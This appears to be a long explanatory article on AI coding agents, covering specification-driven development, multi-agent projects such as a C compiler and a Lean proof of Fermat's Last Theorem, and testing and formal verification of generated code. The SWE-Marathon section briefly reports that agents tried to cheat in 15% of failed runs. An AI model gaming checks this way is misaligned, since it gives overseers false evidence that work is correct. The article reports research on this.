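Teams differ in how long they keep the specification. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes three levels. In spec-first work, the specification guides the initial coding. In spec-anchored work, the team maintains it alongside the code. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and agents regenerate the code.

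*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and a study of 266 active projects. It also reports specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all added since the start of 2025. Developers mostly wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small fixes.

The method depends on someone reading the documents, but most of the interviewees who had not built such a tool read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

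The code can also differ from the specification. If the specification allows exports of up to 50,000 rows and the agent sets the limit at 5,000, the agent has drifted from the specification. If the team later raises the limit and nobody updates the document, the specification has decayed. An automatic check can detect either mismatch but can't determine which number is right.

Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting, took about twice as long, and didn't provably improve the code. *SpecFirst* (2026) found that having an agent start by writing a specification of the program's behavior raised costs by 48% to 130%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may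 come from the developer working out the goal, in which case a short plan might work as well.

Some requirements apply to every task, so a team can write them once. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) tested a fixed text placed before each request for code that handles money, time, repeated operations or access rights. The researchers chose their hypotheses and analysis in advance and report a consistent benefit across five models. A rule that no download may bypass the permission check would fit well in such a text.

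### Does a detailed specification save any work?

*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, disputes the idea that specifications are simpler than the code they describe. By the time a document fixes the export's encoding, column order, row limit and error messages, it may well be longer than the thirty lines of code it was supposed to save. The objection has some support in practice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78% of specifications contain implementation detail, and three quarters of those name specifics such as functions, file paths or library versions. Two of the most widely used tools explicitly tell users to leave such detail out.

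Brooker (2026) replies that programmers have moved up a level of abstraction before, from switches to instructions to lines of code, and that specifications are the next level. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon, which makes the specification tool Kiro. Unlike a compiler, a model may turn the same text into different programs, but Brooker doesn't consider this a serious problem. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* adds that programmers have always worked from incomplete descriptions, for example by installing libraries after reading a short introduction and rarely inspecting the code.

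A short specification can be enough for some programs. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent, which then built another working agent from the same text. The specification could be that short because a model's training data already covers what coding agents usually do. A specification for a particular company's invoicing software would also need to include rules that the training data doesn't cover, such as who may download the invoices.

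The objection is therefore strongest for decisions that competent programmers would make differently, where the difference matters. Those decisions take work in any language, but a specification can leave out the many others that a model will handle acceptably by default. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* similarly argues that total effort is usually lowest with a moderately detailed specification, which has some structure, examples that make the intent clear and enough executable checks that reviewers don't have to guess.

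### Calling a human back

Even a good specification won't anticipate everything, so an agent needs a way to stop and get a decision. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this, called structured agentic software engineering, which replaces informal chat with version-controlled documents. A human writes a brief that sets out the goal, along with guides to the workflow and the team's practices. When the agent meets a trade-off or ambiguity it can't settle, it sends a Consultation Request Pack to the human's inbox, and the human's answer goes into the project's permanent record. The agent submits its finished work with evidence that it is ready to merge.

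With the CSV export, the agent might find the approvers' email addresses, list the options (include them, omit them, or include them only for administrators) and wait for an answer. The answer would be recorded, so an agent adding a PDF export a year later could use it.

Hassan and colleagues expect this structure to remain useful as models improve. Software goals involve priorities and risks that a person has to answer for, so an organization has to decide what it can responsibly delegate. They also cite research in which higher levels of automation often moved failures from the work itself to its supervision.

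The paper presents its proposal as a vision and doesn't test it. Even a well-designed request form helps only if the agent recognizes when to send it, and the models in HiL-Bench did badly at that.

In *Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code*, Hoda (2025) argues that this proposal and others like it still concentrate on programming. Hoda wants research to also cover requirements, design, operations and ethics, with humans deciding how much independence agents have in each. The paper cites early evidence that AI speeds up individuals without fixing teamwork problems. The criticism is a little unfair to Hassan and colleagues, whose briefs and consultation requests are partly tools for requirements. But it identified a real gap, and most of the experiments with simulated clients came later.

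The simulated client in those experiments always has the answer, but real clients often don't. The customer who asked for a CSV file may never have thought about encoding, and the finance and privacy teams may want different columns. An agent would then have to help people decide what they want, as well as ask about what they have already decided. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees said that drafting a specification with an agent had helped them work out what they wanted, but none of these benchmarks measures this kind of help.

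## Long projects and teams of agents

A single agent can add the CSV export in one session. Rewriting the whole invoice application in another language could take an agent, or a team of agents, days. Over that time, the agent's history outgrows its context window, a bad early decision can affect most of the code, and agents working in parallel interfere with one another's work.

At 1,000 tokens per step, even a million-token context window is full after 1,000 steps. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long software tasks, and the median run took 2,347 steps. A harness can handle this by summarizing the history or by starting new sessions in which agents read notes from earlier ones. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini started every session with an empty context and told the agents to keep extensive progress files. But if an agent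 spends three hours finding out that a PDF library can't print negative amounts and doesn't write that down, an agent in a later session may choose the same library.

Early design mistakes take more work to fix as the project grows. Suppose the agent decides on the first morning to store invoice amounts as floating-point numbers, a format that can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. Tests on single invoices pass. By the fourth day, forty files use this format in calculations, and somebody notices that the yearly totals are a cent out. The fix would have taken one line on the first morning, but now it requires checking every calculation in those files.

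Conflicts between agents' changes can be hard to notice. Git, the program most projects use to track changes, reports a conflict if two agents change the same lines, but it can miss incompatible changes in different files. Suppose the invoice application has a function that returns true or false depending on whether a customer may see an invoice. One agent changes it to return text such as "allowed" or "denied" and updates the existing code that uses it. Meanwhile, a second agent writes the CSV export in another file, which still treats the result as true or false. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict. Because Python counts any non-empty text as true, the export treats "denied" as permission and lets every customer download every invoice.

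### How a team of agents divides the work

In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic (2026) calls the orchestrator-subagent pattern, a coordinator hands parts of the job to sub-agents, or workers. On a software project, the cycle typically looks like this:

1. The coordinator splits the job into tasks and puts them on a shared list, noting which tasks depend on others.
2. A worker claims a task, so that no other worker starts it.
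3. The worker edits its own copy of the repository, where its half-finished changes can't break anyone else's tests.
4. When its tests pass, the worker brings in the latest version of the main code, resolves any conflicts and runs the tests again.
5. The worker merges its change and marks the task as done, which frees others to start on tasks that depend on it.

Step 4 runs the tests again because two changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. This second run would catch the permissions error above only if one of the tests tried to download a forbidden invoice.

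The shared list also cuts down on messages, because workers can look up the state of the project and need to ask less. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to exchange information, or 120 pairs for 16 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. If the workers communicate only with the coordinator, 1,000 agents need just 999 channels, but the coordinator has to keep up with all of them.

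According to Anthropic, single agents handle most business workflows effectively, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

### One agent on a long task

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, such as building a chat service like Slack, writing a C compiler, and translating Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many servers) into another programming language. The task writers estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while agents had 2 to 10 hours. The instructions describe the result but not how to achieve it, and most tasks include some tests that the agent can run as it works. Stricter hidden checks then decide whether the agent passes. For some products, a second agent also tries out the interface, and the product has to pass both the hidden checks and this trial.

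Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, but a few very large runs raised the average to 27.2 million. Models wrote about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest were history that the harness sent again with each call.

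The study also classified 526 failed runs from half of the tasks. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time, partly because the agents didn't know their time limits. In the rest, the agent tried to cheat (15%), stopped early (8%) or checked its work poorly (4%). The model that classified the runs also found some weakness in how the agent checked its work in all but two of the 526. That label is too broad to explain much, because better testing could have caught nearly any failure on a hidden test.

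Some runs got stuck, including one in which the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code passed 41.9% of the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% of those with the most. One harness passed none of the 71 runs in which it summarized the history, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. Both repetition and summarizing may be symptoms of a hard task rather than causes of failure.

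The models in this study, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the strongest available. The newer *Marathoner* (2026) reports that a model with only 9 billion parameters, trained for very long tasks, outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon. This suggests that such training helps a great deal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is also an older model, so the comparison gives little idea of how the best models of late 2026 would score.

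Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, drew a more favorable conclusion from its own benchmark, MirrorCode, in an April 2026 announcement subtitled "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Each of MirrorCode's 24 tasks requires the agent to write a program from scratch that reproduces the behavior of an existing one. Desai and colleagues object that the benchmark relies on a single method of checking. Still, the two benchmarks' results don't really contradict each other. The shortest task in SWE-Marathon would take an expert a full working week, so an agent that passes even a fifth of its attempts sometimes does a week's work or more.

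### Two agents on one codebase

Adding a second agent should help, at least when the job divides neatly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on jobs that don't. Each of its 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries, consists of two features that can coexist but affect overlapping code. Two agents each worked on one feature in a separate copy of the code, and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

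Across five models, pairs of agents were on average 30% less successful than one agent doing both jobs. The gap was about 50% for the leading models, and pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of tasks.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but had no clear effect on success. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. The agents mostly used messages to agree on where each would edit, and said too little about what the code should do. One pair correctly agreed on which lines each would edit but still failed because the agents never discussed the parameter values that both features relied on.

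Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the partner couldn't check because it had no access to that agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that drop probably has nothing to do with teamwork, because each new agent may bring another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeds 83% of the time, all features would succeed 68.6% of the time with two, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual results for three and four agents are lower, so coordination seems to account for the rest.

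CooperBench also makes cooperation harder than necessary. In 77% of tasks, even the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted. A competent coordinator would give both features to one agent or schedule them one after the other. The result is best read as a warning about splitting work carelessly. Bhati (2026) similarly concludes in *Beyond Code Generation* that teams of agents may need explicit ownership boundaries, shared state and a coordinator that can decide which evidence counts.

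Teams of agents running newer models merge more of their work, though in some cases this is because the agents rarely edit the same files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Teams of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 opened around 900 pull requests per team and merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but each agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged reliably.

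Agents running the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch with the same name. People would have picked different names without discussing it. Shared task lists help because an agent that tries to claim a taken task has to choose another.

All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed humans could play, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning fixed roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

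### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, in a project that Willison (2026) dates to early February 2026. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, for three families of processors. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

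The team had no coordinator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own sandboxed container. Agents claimed tasks by adding text files to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second file and that agent had to pick another. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because that is effectively one giant test, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

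Carlini solved this problem by using a new test program, which compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the cause. If it failed, the agent could hand some of them back to GCC and try again until it had isolated the bad ones. This let each agent work on different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

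Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he chose the overall goal and some of the design, collected test suites, and wrote new tests when he saw agents making a particular kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added continuous integration with stricter checks. He also shortened the test output to save context, and added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests.

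The compiler still has serious defects:

- It relies on GCC for a small part of the startup code on one family of processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
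- It fails on some projects, so it can't simply replace an existing compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but couldn't, because fixes often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Lattner thinks design and long-term care of the code become more important as AI automates implementation.

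### A proof with 29,511 theorems

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing out every step in Lean, a language that a computer can check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents' proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

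According to Anthropic, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores the whole project as a graph of statements. Suppose an agent is trying to prove statement A and finds that it would follow from B and C. The agent adds B and C to the graph and proves A on the assumption that both are true. Other agents then work on B and C, perhaps splitting them further. The proof of A is complete once the agents have proved every statement that A depends on.

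When the proof of statement A relies on statement B, an agent working on A needs to know what B says but not how anyone will prove it. The agent can therefore start before B is proved, and no later change to B's proof can damage its work. But if B is false, the work on A is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and so caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at predicting how long a job would take. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step called Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening.

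The only mathematics or Lean the humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. One researcher directed the work with occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking for Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents had a lot to build on, including a published proof to follow, Lean's main mathematical library (Mathlib), and 106 files they adapted from two existing projects.

A second run shows how much of this help a stronger model still needs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem again with general-purpose tools.

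| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the models wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 2 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a shared database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
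| Starting point | The goal, a published proof and existing libraries | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch, and 47 lemmas from the first run |

The second team started with a much better plan, which divided the theorem into 59 milestones and a final goal, and some of the smaller results were already available. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the head start. It does show that agents can coordinate on this scale without a specialized platform. Hardware was a greater constraint, since more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

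Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second. Input would add to both figures, perhaps substantially, since the compiler agents read 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

Lean and two independent checking programs accepted the first proof, so it has no known gaps in its logic, but it is poorly written. Anthropic acknowledges that most of it isn't in a form Mathlib would accept, and a second proof is one-seventh as long, which suggests that much of the first was unnecessary.

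### Why some projects split well

Lean can check each proof as soon as an agent submits it, whether or not the other 29,510 theorems are finished. Once Lean accepts a proof, people can use the theorem without reading the proof. A function in ordinary software is harder to check in isolation, because it can return the right answer and still be too slow for the page that calls it, or change a record that another function reads.

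Carlini gave the compiler project a similar check when he brought in GCC. Before that, the agents could tell that the kernel didn't work but not which of their changes caused the failure. Agents in SWE-Marathon have a similar problem because hidden tests check the finished product, and an agent has to work out for itself whether each part is right.

Finding security flaws divides well among agents for a different reason. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't harm the others' work. When Anthropic compared a cooperating team with agents that searched separately, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw found in the parts of the code that both searched.

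A good judge can't give a model an ability it lacks. The compiler agents could measure exactly how far their startup code exceeded Linux's limit, but they still couldn't shrink it enough. The Fermat agents had a good judge and also a route to the proof that mathematicians had known for 30 years. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same proof, considers the result an extraordinary achievement in formalization, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

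Most products have neither a known way to build them nor an automatic way to judge the result. The agents building the fantasy game could check that the server started, but they had no test that could show the game wasn't fun to play. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work, even though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

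A team can sometimes create the missing check on the agents' work. In the rewrite of the invoice application, it can run the same invoices through the old and new versions and compare the results, one function at a time. Translating a program between programming languages is therefore a much better job for a group of agents than building a new product of the same size. The comparison can't show whether customers would like a different invoice page, and it will miss any mistake that the new version copies from the old one.

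## Testing and proving that generated code is correct

New code usually has no older version to compare against, so the test oracle is normally a set of tests that include the expected answers. An agent can write hundreds of these tests in a few minutes, but the expected answers can be wrong if it misinterprets the task.

Suppose an online shop sells wine only to customers who are at least 18. An agent misreads this as "over 18" and writes `age > 18`. It then writes a test that expects the shop to turn away an 18-year-old. The test passes, and the shop refuses customers it should serve. The agent misread the rule rather than deliberately gaming the test. This is an example of the test oracle problem. A computer can run any number of tests, but it needs an independent source for the right answers.

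### Tests that repeat the mistake

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that five models had written for short programming tasks, then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

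Seeing the code seems to have caused the difference. Models that had both the description and the code did barely better than models that had only the code. Prompting the models to reason step by step or double-check the tests didn't close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained it. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers left out the easiest faults and used small or older models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

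When a test is wrong, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests written by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and found that roughly 80% or more had a valid input but the wrong expected output.

Wrong tests can also make a fault harder to remove. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

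When a developer fixes such a fault, the test fails, and they have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Every pull request in this experiment contained a fault, so the share of harmful tests in an ordinary project should be lower.

The obvious remedy is to write the tests from the requirements, in a separate session, before the agent sees any code. If there are no written requirements, a model can first describe what the code is meant to do and then write tests from that description. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that this approach led to fewer misguided tests and found more bugs. But Konstantinou and colleagues found that summarizing the code first worked less well than using the original task description,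 presumably because a summary of faulty code can include the fault.

Human review helps less than one might hope. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still need to check the expected answers, even when a model takes them from a plain-language specification. Yet a study of how well programmers do this has the title *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). (An assertion is the line of a test that compares the result with the expected answer.)

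### Testing the tests

Teams often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. Coverage is a weak guide to whether the tests would catch a mistake. Here is the correct version of the age rule:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
```

Tests at ages 10 and 30 run every line, so coverage is 100%. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught that copy, which is called a mutant. The table shows what four mutants return, with wrong answers in bold:

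| Condition | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 18 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (correct) | no | yes | yes | no |
| `age < 18` | **yes** | **no** | **no** | **yes** |
| `age == 18` | no | **no** | yes | no |
| `age > 18` | no | yes | **no** | no |
| `age >= 17` | no | yes | yes | **yes** |

The tests at 10 and 30 catch two of the four mutants, a mutation score of 50%. These tests miss the change from "at least" to "more than", which a test at 18 catches. A test at 17 catches the last mutant.

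Some mutants can't be caught because they behave the same as the original code. For example, `age > 17` gives the same answers as `age >= 18` when ages are whole numbers. No method can identify every such mutant, so a mutation score is approximate.

A high score also doesn't solve the oracle problem. If an agent starts from the mistaken rule `age > 18`, it can write tests at 17, 18 and 19 that catch any single change to the rule's comparison sign or number, but the shop will still turn away 18-year-olds.

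### Filtering generated tests

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe an early industrial system called TestGen-LLM. A model proposed additions to tests that people had written, and the system put each proposal through three filters. The percentages are shares of all generated tests in a trial on two Instagram products:

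1. Does the test build, so that it can run at all? 75% did.
2. Does it pass five times in a row? 57% did.
3. Does it raise coverage? 25% did.

At later events where Meta's engineers gathered to write tests, they accepted 73% of the system's recommendations.

The second filter discards every failing test, including any that found a bug. A test can fail because either the code or the expected answer is wrong, and without an oracle the system couldn't determine which. The surviving tests therefore check only that the code keeps its current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct. The third filter can also discard useful tests. In the age example, it would discard the test at 18 because that test adds no coverage to the tests at 10 and 30.

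*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for tests that fail on a proposed change. A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer meant to do, and lists ways the change could go wrong. The system turns those risks into mutants of the old code and generates tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutants. It then runs these tests on the changed code. A failure shows that the change altered some behavior, and further automatic checks screen out likely false alarms.

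Engineers ultimately decide whether a program's behavior is correct. Becker and colleagues asked 41 engineers whether the change in behavior was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Most of the other reports were presumably false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one.

### Do agents' own tests help them?

Agents also write tests for their own use while fixing a bug, as in the date example earlier. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Models with similar scores wrote tests at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

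Chen and colleagues then told two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest change was for Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write tests but read 49% fewer tokens.

One likely reason for the small effect is that the agents used these files mostly to see what the program did, rather than to test it, and they could see that in other ways. All five models that wrote enough files to analyze used more print statements than assertions that check a value. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task.

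Testing may still be useful despite this result, because agents in every condition could run the project's existing tests, and the data can't rule out a loss of several percentage points for the models told not to write test files. Existing tests also seem to help more than tests an agent writes itself. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gave two agents a well-chosen selection of existing tests, and the agents solved 8% and 9% more issues. Those tests contain information about the project that the agent may not have.

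### Random inputs

Some kinds of testing, such as property-based testing, don't need an expected answer for each input. A developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the CSV export, the rule might be that reading the file back gives the same invoices that went in. The tool might try a company name containing a comma, a quotation mark and a line break. But an export that includes invoices the customer isn't allowed to see could still pass this test.

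Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input and usually counts only crashes and hangs as failures. A black-box fuzzer ignores how the program works, while a coverage-guided fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps modifying the inputs that reach new parts.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used both kinds to compare agents' code with established human code. Agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt ten Linux utilities in C, including `grep`, `less` and `make`. They worked from the manuals and couldn't look at the original code. The workflow had separate stages for writing tests, designing, coding and two rounds of auditing, and a person settled ambiguities. The researchers then fuzzed both versions of each program and traced every failure to its cause:

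| | Human-written | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one failure | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Distinct crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Distinct hangs | 4 | 3 |

Three of the agents' five failures, including both crashes, came from existing libraries that the human versions also used. In one of the other two, `ptx`, a program that builds indexes, took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file because its algorithm was inefficient.

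This is good evidence that agents can write robust C code within a careful process. It doesn't show that their programs are as complete as the human versions, and some avoided a crash by doing less. For example, the agents' file-transfer program silently drops accented letters typed at its prompt, so it never reaches a library bug that crashes the human version.

Passing the agents' tests was poor evidence that a program was complete. The agents' version of `less` passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests but accepted eleven options that had no effect. Their version of `make`, a tool that builds other software, passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. The repairs took about another week.

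### How a proof of correctness works

Even 100 million random inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Formal verification covers all of them. An agent supplies the code and a proof that it meets its specification, and a separate program accepts or rejects them. Here is a function in Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, that finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
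  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r in nums
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= r
{
  r := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant r in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= r
  {
    if nums[i] > r { r := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. If the list isn't empty, the result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. The `invariant` lines, which are the main part of the proof, state facts that must be true before the loop starts and after each pass. The last one means that `r` is at least as large as every number examined so far. When the loop ends, the program has examined the whole list, so the last invariant guarantees what the second `ensures` line requires.

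Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, pass these claims to an automatic solver, which fills in the small steps. Lean requires a more explicit proof and checks it with a small program called a kernel. *AlgoVeri* (February 2026) found that models did best in Dafny. With Verus they often made syntax errors, and in Lean they cited theorems that didn't exist.

### Current success rates

Models have quickly become better at writing proofs. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, tested ten models in the spring. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried the proof task again in October with Claude Opus 5.5. An older benchmark, DafnyBench, asks models to restore missing proof hints in existing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026)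 reports DafnyBench scores over time.

| Benchmark | What the model must write | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing proof hints | 68% originally, 89% in a later test |
| VeriContest, spring | Code | 97.5% |
| VeriContest, spring | Specification | 57.2% |
| VeriContest, spring | Verus proof | 13.8% |
| VeriContest, spring | All three | 6.8% |
| VeriContest, October | Lean proof | 100% |

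Serbanuta and colleagues translated each program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems to prove. Agents could fill in the proofs but couldn't change the code or the theorems. The agents proved all the theorems in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. For a program that reverses the digits of a whole number, the agent worked out a loop invariant (that continuing from the current state leads to the expected answer) and finished the proof in about two minutes.

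Much of the gain came from feedback. The spring scores count only a single attempt, while the agents in October could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions. When Serbanuta and colleagues returned to Verus and tested Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

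In a second run, the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643 because a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first. Proving a small program correct is now cheap if it already has a good specification.

### What a proof leaves open

A checker can't determine whether the specification describes the intended behavior. If the `Max` specification required only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

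Weak specifications are common in generated code. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method for generating Dafny code on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked that they would finish and wouldn't read past the end of a list, for example, but not that they gave the right answer. The model was following the example in its instructions, which had no `ensures` line either, but the acceptance rate is still a very misleading measure of correctness.

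Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which ties every program to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that many of the specifications didn't capture what the problem required.

Specifications also tend to leave out speed and memory. *AxDafny* (2026) produced solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems and proved that they met their specifications. Only 6 passed the contest's tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Converting the programs to Python, a slow language, probably made the problem worse.

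A proof also relies on the software and hardware beneath the program. In a project described by Lean (2026), an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that a Claude agent then fuzzed the code more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the proved code. The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had tried to prove correct. Hardware is a similar gap, because a proof about source code normally assumes that the processor and memory work as described.

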